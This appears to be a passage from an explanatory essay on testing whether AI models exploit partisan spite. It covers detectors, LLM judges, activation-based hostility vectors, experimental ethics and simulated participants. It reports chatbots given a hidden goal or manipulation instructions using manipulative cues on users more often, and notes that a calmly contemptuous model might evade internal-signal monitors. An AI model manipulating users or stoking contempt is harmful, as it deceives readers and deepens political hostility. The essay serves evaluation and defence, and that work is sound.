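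A small test can make a harmful model look safe. If an evaluator tests 100 people per message and finds no significant difference in warmth, the spiteful message could still have lowered readers' warmth by several degrees. A company should therefore publish the range of effects its test could not rule out, along with the verdict.

### Can software spot ragebait?

An evaluator needs software to check millions of messages. In *From Detection to Characterization*, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) built a ragebait detector for Japanese posts on X. They had an LLM label posts by whether the author seemed to want to anger or provoke readers and whether readers would probably react that way. They then trained smaller models on the labels.

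The final detector agreed with the LLM's labels on 84% of 2,000 test posts. It flagged 86% of the posts labelled ragebait, and 83% of the posts it flagged had that label. But the labels are debatable, because two people who labelled 200 posts agreed with the LLM about 75% of the time and with each other 78.5% of the time.

The detector's flags would also be less reliable in ordinary use, because half the test posts were ragebait, while the LLM labelled only 4.1% of a random sample of posts that had attracted some attention as ragebait. The test results imply that the detector wrongly flags about 18% of posts that aren't ragebait. Out of 10,000 typical posts, it would catch about 354 of the 411 ragebait posts and wrongly flag about 1,740 others, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

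That calculation is probably too pessimistic. When Qi and colleagues ran the detector on 17.4 million posts, it flagged 6.4% of them, far below the 21% that the calculation predicts. Many of the harmless posts in the test came from a pool that an earlier detector had flagged as suspicious, so they were unusually hard to classify. If 4.1% of the 17.4 million were ragebait and the detector caught 86% of those, a little over half its flags were correct, so an evaluator still couldn't treat a flag as proof.

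Detecting ragebait is also a poor way to detect appeals to spite. Qi and colleagues' detector looks for posts that upset their readers, and 27% of replies to the posts it flagged expressed anger, compared with 4% of replies to other posts. But a joke about the other party's humiliation may delight its intended audience. Ragebait can also be hostile without being partisan, as in one of the study's examples, which complains that hardly anyone in the world is decent. The eight-attitude classifier that Piccardi and colleagues used is better suited to the task, although it wasn't designed to detect pleasure at opponents' suffering either.

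LLM judges have similar trouble with borderline cases. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was 95% accurate on clear examples of the eight cues, but it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts who reviewed a small sample agreed slightly more often with the judge than with the ordinary people who had labeled the replies, but they didn't agree much with either. Evaluators should therefore have people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged messages, and use the error rates to correct the judge's totals.

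### Signals inside the model

Researchers who can inspect a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, might be able to detect hostility before it appears in the model's output. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations when it gave hostile and non-hostile responses to members of another group. The average difference gave them a "hostility vector", a pattern they could look for in other activations.

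When the researchers added the pattern to the model's activations, the average hostility of its responses rose from 1.63 to 4.44 on a 5-point scale, and when they subtracted it, the average fell to 1.40.

Abdurahman and colleagues report how far apart the signals were, which gives rough error rates if both sets of signals follow bell curves of equal width and the evaluator draws the line halfway between them. On the hostility vector, statements about a physical or material threat from another group differed from statements denying any threat by 3.89 standard deviations, which implies an error rate of about 3%. Subtler material, short stories about threats to a group's values, differed from matched harmless stories by only 1.25 standard deviations on the vector for that kind of threat, which implies an error rate of about 27%.

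The statements behind the 3% error rate described a threat and strongly activated the hostility pattern. An alarm based on this pattern would go off for appeals to fear as well as appeals to spite. The motive comparison is meant to separate the two.

The vector could also miss a model that exploits spite. It comes from scenes in which the model responds with hostility, such as an encounter in a café. A model that calmly writes a contemptuous fundraising email for a client may not produce the same pattern, just as a copywriter can write one without hating anyone. Nobody seems to have tested this on partisan messages, so for now internal signals are better for choosing which conversations to examine than for deciding whether a model has exploited spite.

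### Justified anger and accurate criticism

Some political anger is deserved, so a test that penalised every angry message would favour whichever party had behaved worse. Suppose a state government hid a report about poisoned drinking water. One message describes the families who fell ill and asks for money to replace the pipes. Another gives the same facts, then gloats that the governor's voters will suffer when they lose the election.

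Evaluators can separate the motives by testing what would satisfy readers. After reading, participants could choose between paying to help the families and paying to take money from ordinary voters who had nothing to do with the report. People whose anger is about the water should choose to help the families. If the gloating message leads more people to punish the voters, it has appealed to something other than justified anger. Some participants may believe that the voters share the blame, so researchers would also have to ask participants whether they believe this.

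Accurate criticism is mainly a problem for the judges, who need to know what a group did before they can decide whether criticism of it is fair. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of othering and maligning includes blaming a group without sufficient justification, so a judge who lacks the facts may flag every accusation or let false ones through. Evaluators should give judges the same fact sheet as the model and test them on accurate but harsh articles about both parties. Qi and colleagues' detector does seem able to classify criticism as harmless, since one post in their harmless category complains that a Japanese party punished a politician far too lightly.

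### Experimenting without leaving people more hostile

The experiment tries to stir up contempt, so some participants may leave it more hostile than they arrived. That risk is easier to justify than testing whether AI can recruit terrorists, which Kowal and colleagues say would be unethical, but it still requires precautions.

Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities and investment funds in their studies and stopped participants from looking them up. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on what had really happened. A test of spite could avoid some of this deception by using a real nonpartisan charity. But researchers could not announce the test's purpose in advance, because people who knew it would hide their spite. Participants could instead agree beforehand to read political messages that might be hostile or one-sided.

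A debriefing corrects false beliefs more easily than feelings. Researchers could show participants accurate information about what the other party's supporters think, and offer them a conversation with a chatbot that speaks for the other side. The warmth from such conversations fades within weeks, so researchers should measure participants' feelings again later to check whether the debriefing worked. They should also avoid running the study in the weeks before an election, when even a short-lived change could affect a vote.

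One problem with the money-burning choice is that a real person loses a bonus. Using small sums and carrying out only a few randomly chosen decisions would limit the harm while still giving the choice real consequences.

### What simulated readers are good for

Simulated participants avoid most of these problems and cost almost nothing. Researchers can use them to see which methods a model chooses, but the results may differ from what happens with people. When Akbulut and colleagues had an LLM play the participant, the share of replies with a manipulative cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. They think the simulated participants conversed differently from real ones.

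A third set of simulated conversations served as a baseline. When the researchers told the model only to help the participant decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. Giving the model a goal, without telling it to manipulate, raised that rate roughly twelvefold. A test for spite should include the same kind of neutral conversation. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether contempt comes from the goal or from how the model normally talks about politics.

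Simulated readers can't show whether appeals to spite work on real people. They have no money to lose and no real opponents, and models may portray partisans as stereotypes, as the personas in Antelmi and colleagues' study suggest. If a simulated Republican destroys a simulated Democrat's bonus, the result mostly reflects what the model has learned about how people describe Republicans.

### Harm that appears only across many users

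Even a good experiment can miss an effect that is tiny for each person but reaches millions of people. Detecting a 0.2-degree shift in warmth would take about 68,000 people per group, even after adjusting for their earlier ratings. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that minor harm to individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society, and that studies of one person talking to one chatbot only partly address this.

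A company with millions of users could run a test of that size on its own product. It would randomly assign consenting users to either the ordinary chatbot or a version that avoids contempt for political groups, then survey both groups after several months. It could also track how often political replies contain contempt and whether the rate differs by party, without storing the conversations.

Companies would have to repeat these checks because a model can change after release. A customer who trains it on audience reactions may make it more contemptuous than the version that passed. If a customer publishes the output elsewhere, as the YouTube channels did, the AI company never sees how viewers respond. Only the platform could test that, by varying how often it recommends such videos and asking viewers how they feel about the other side.
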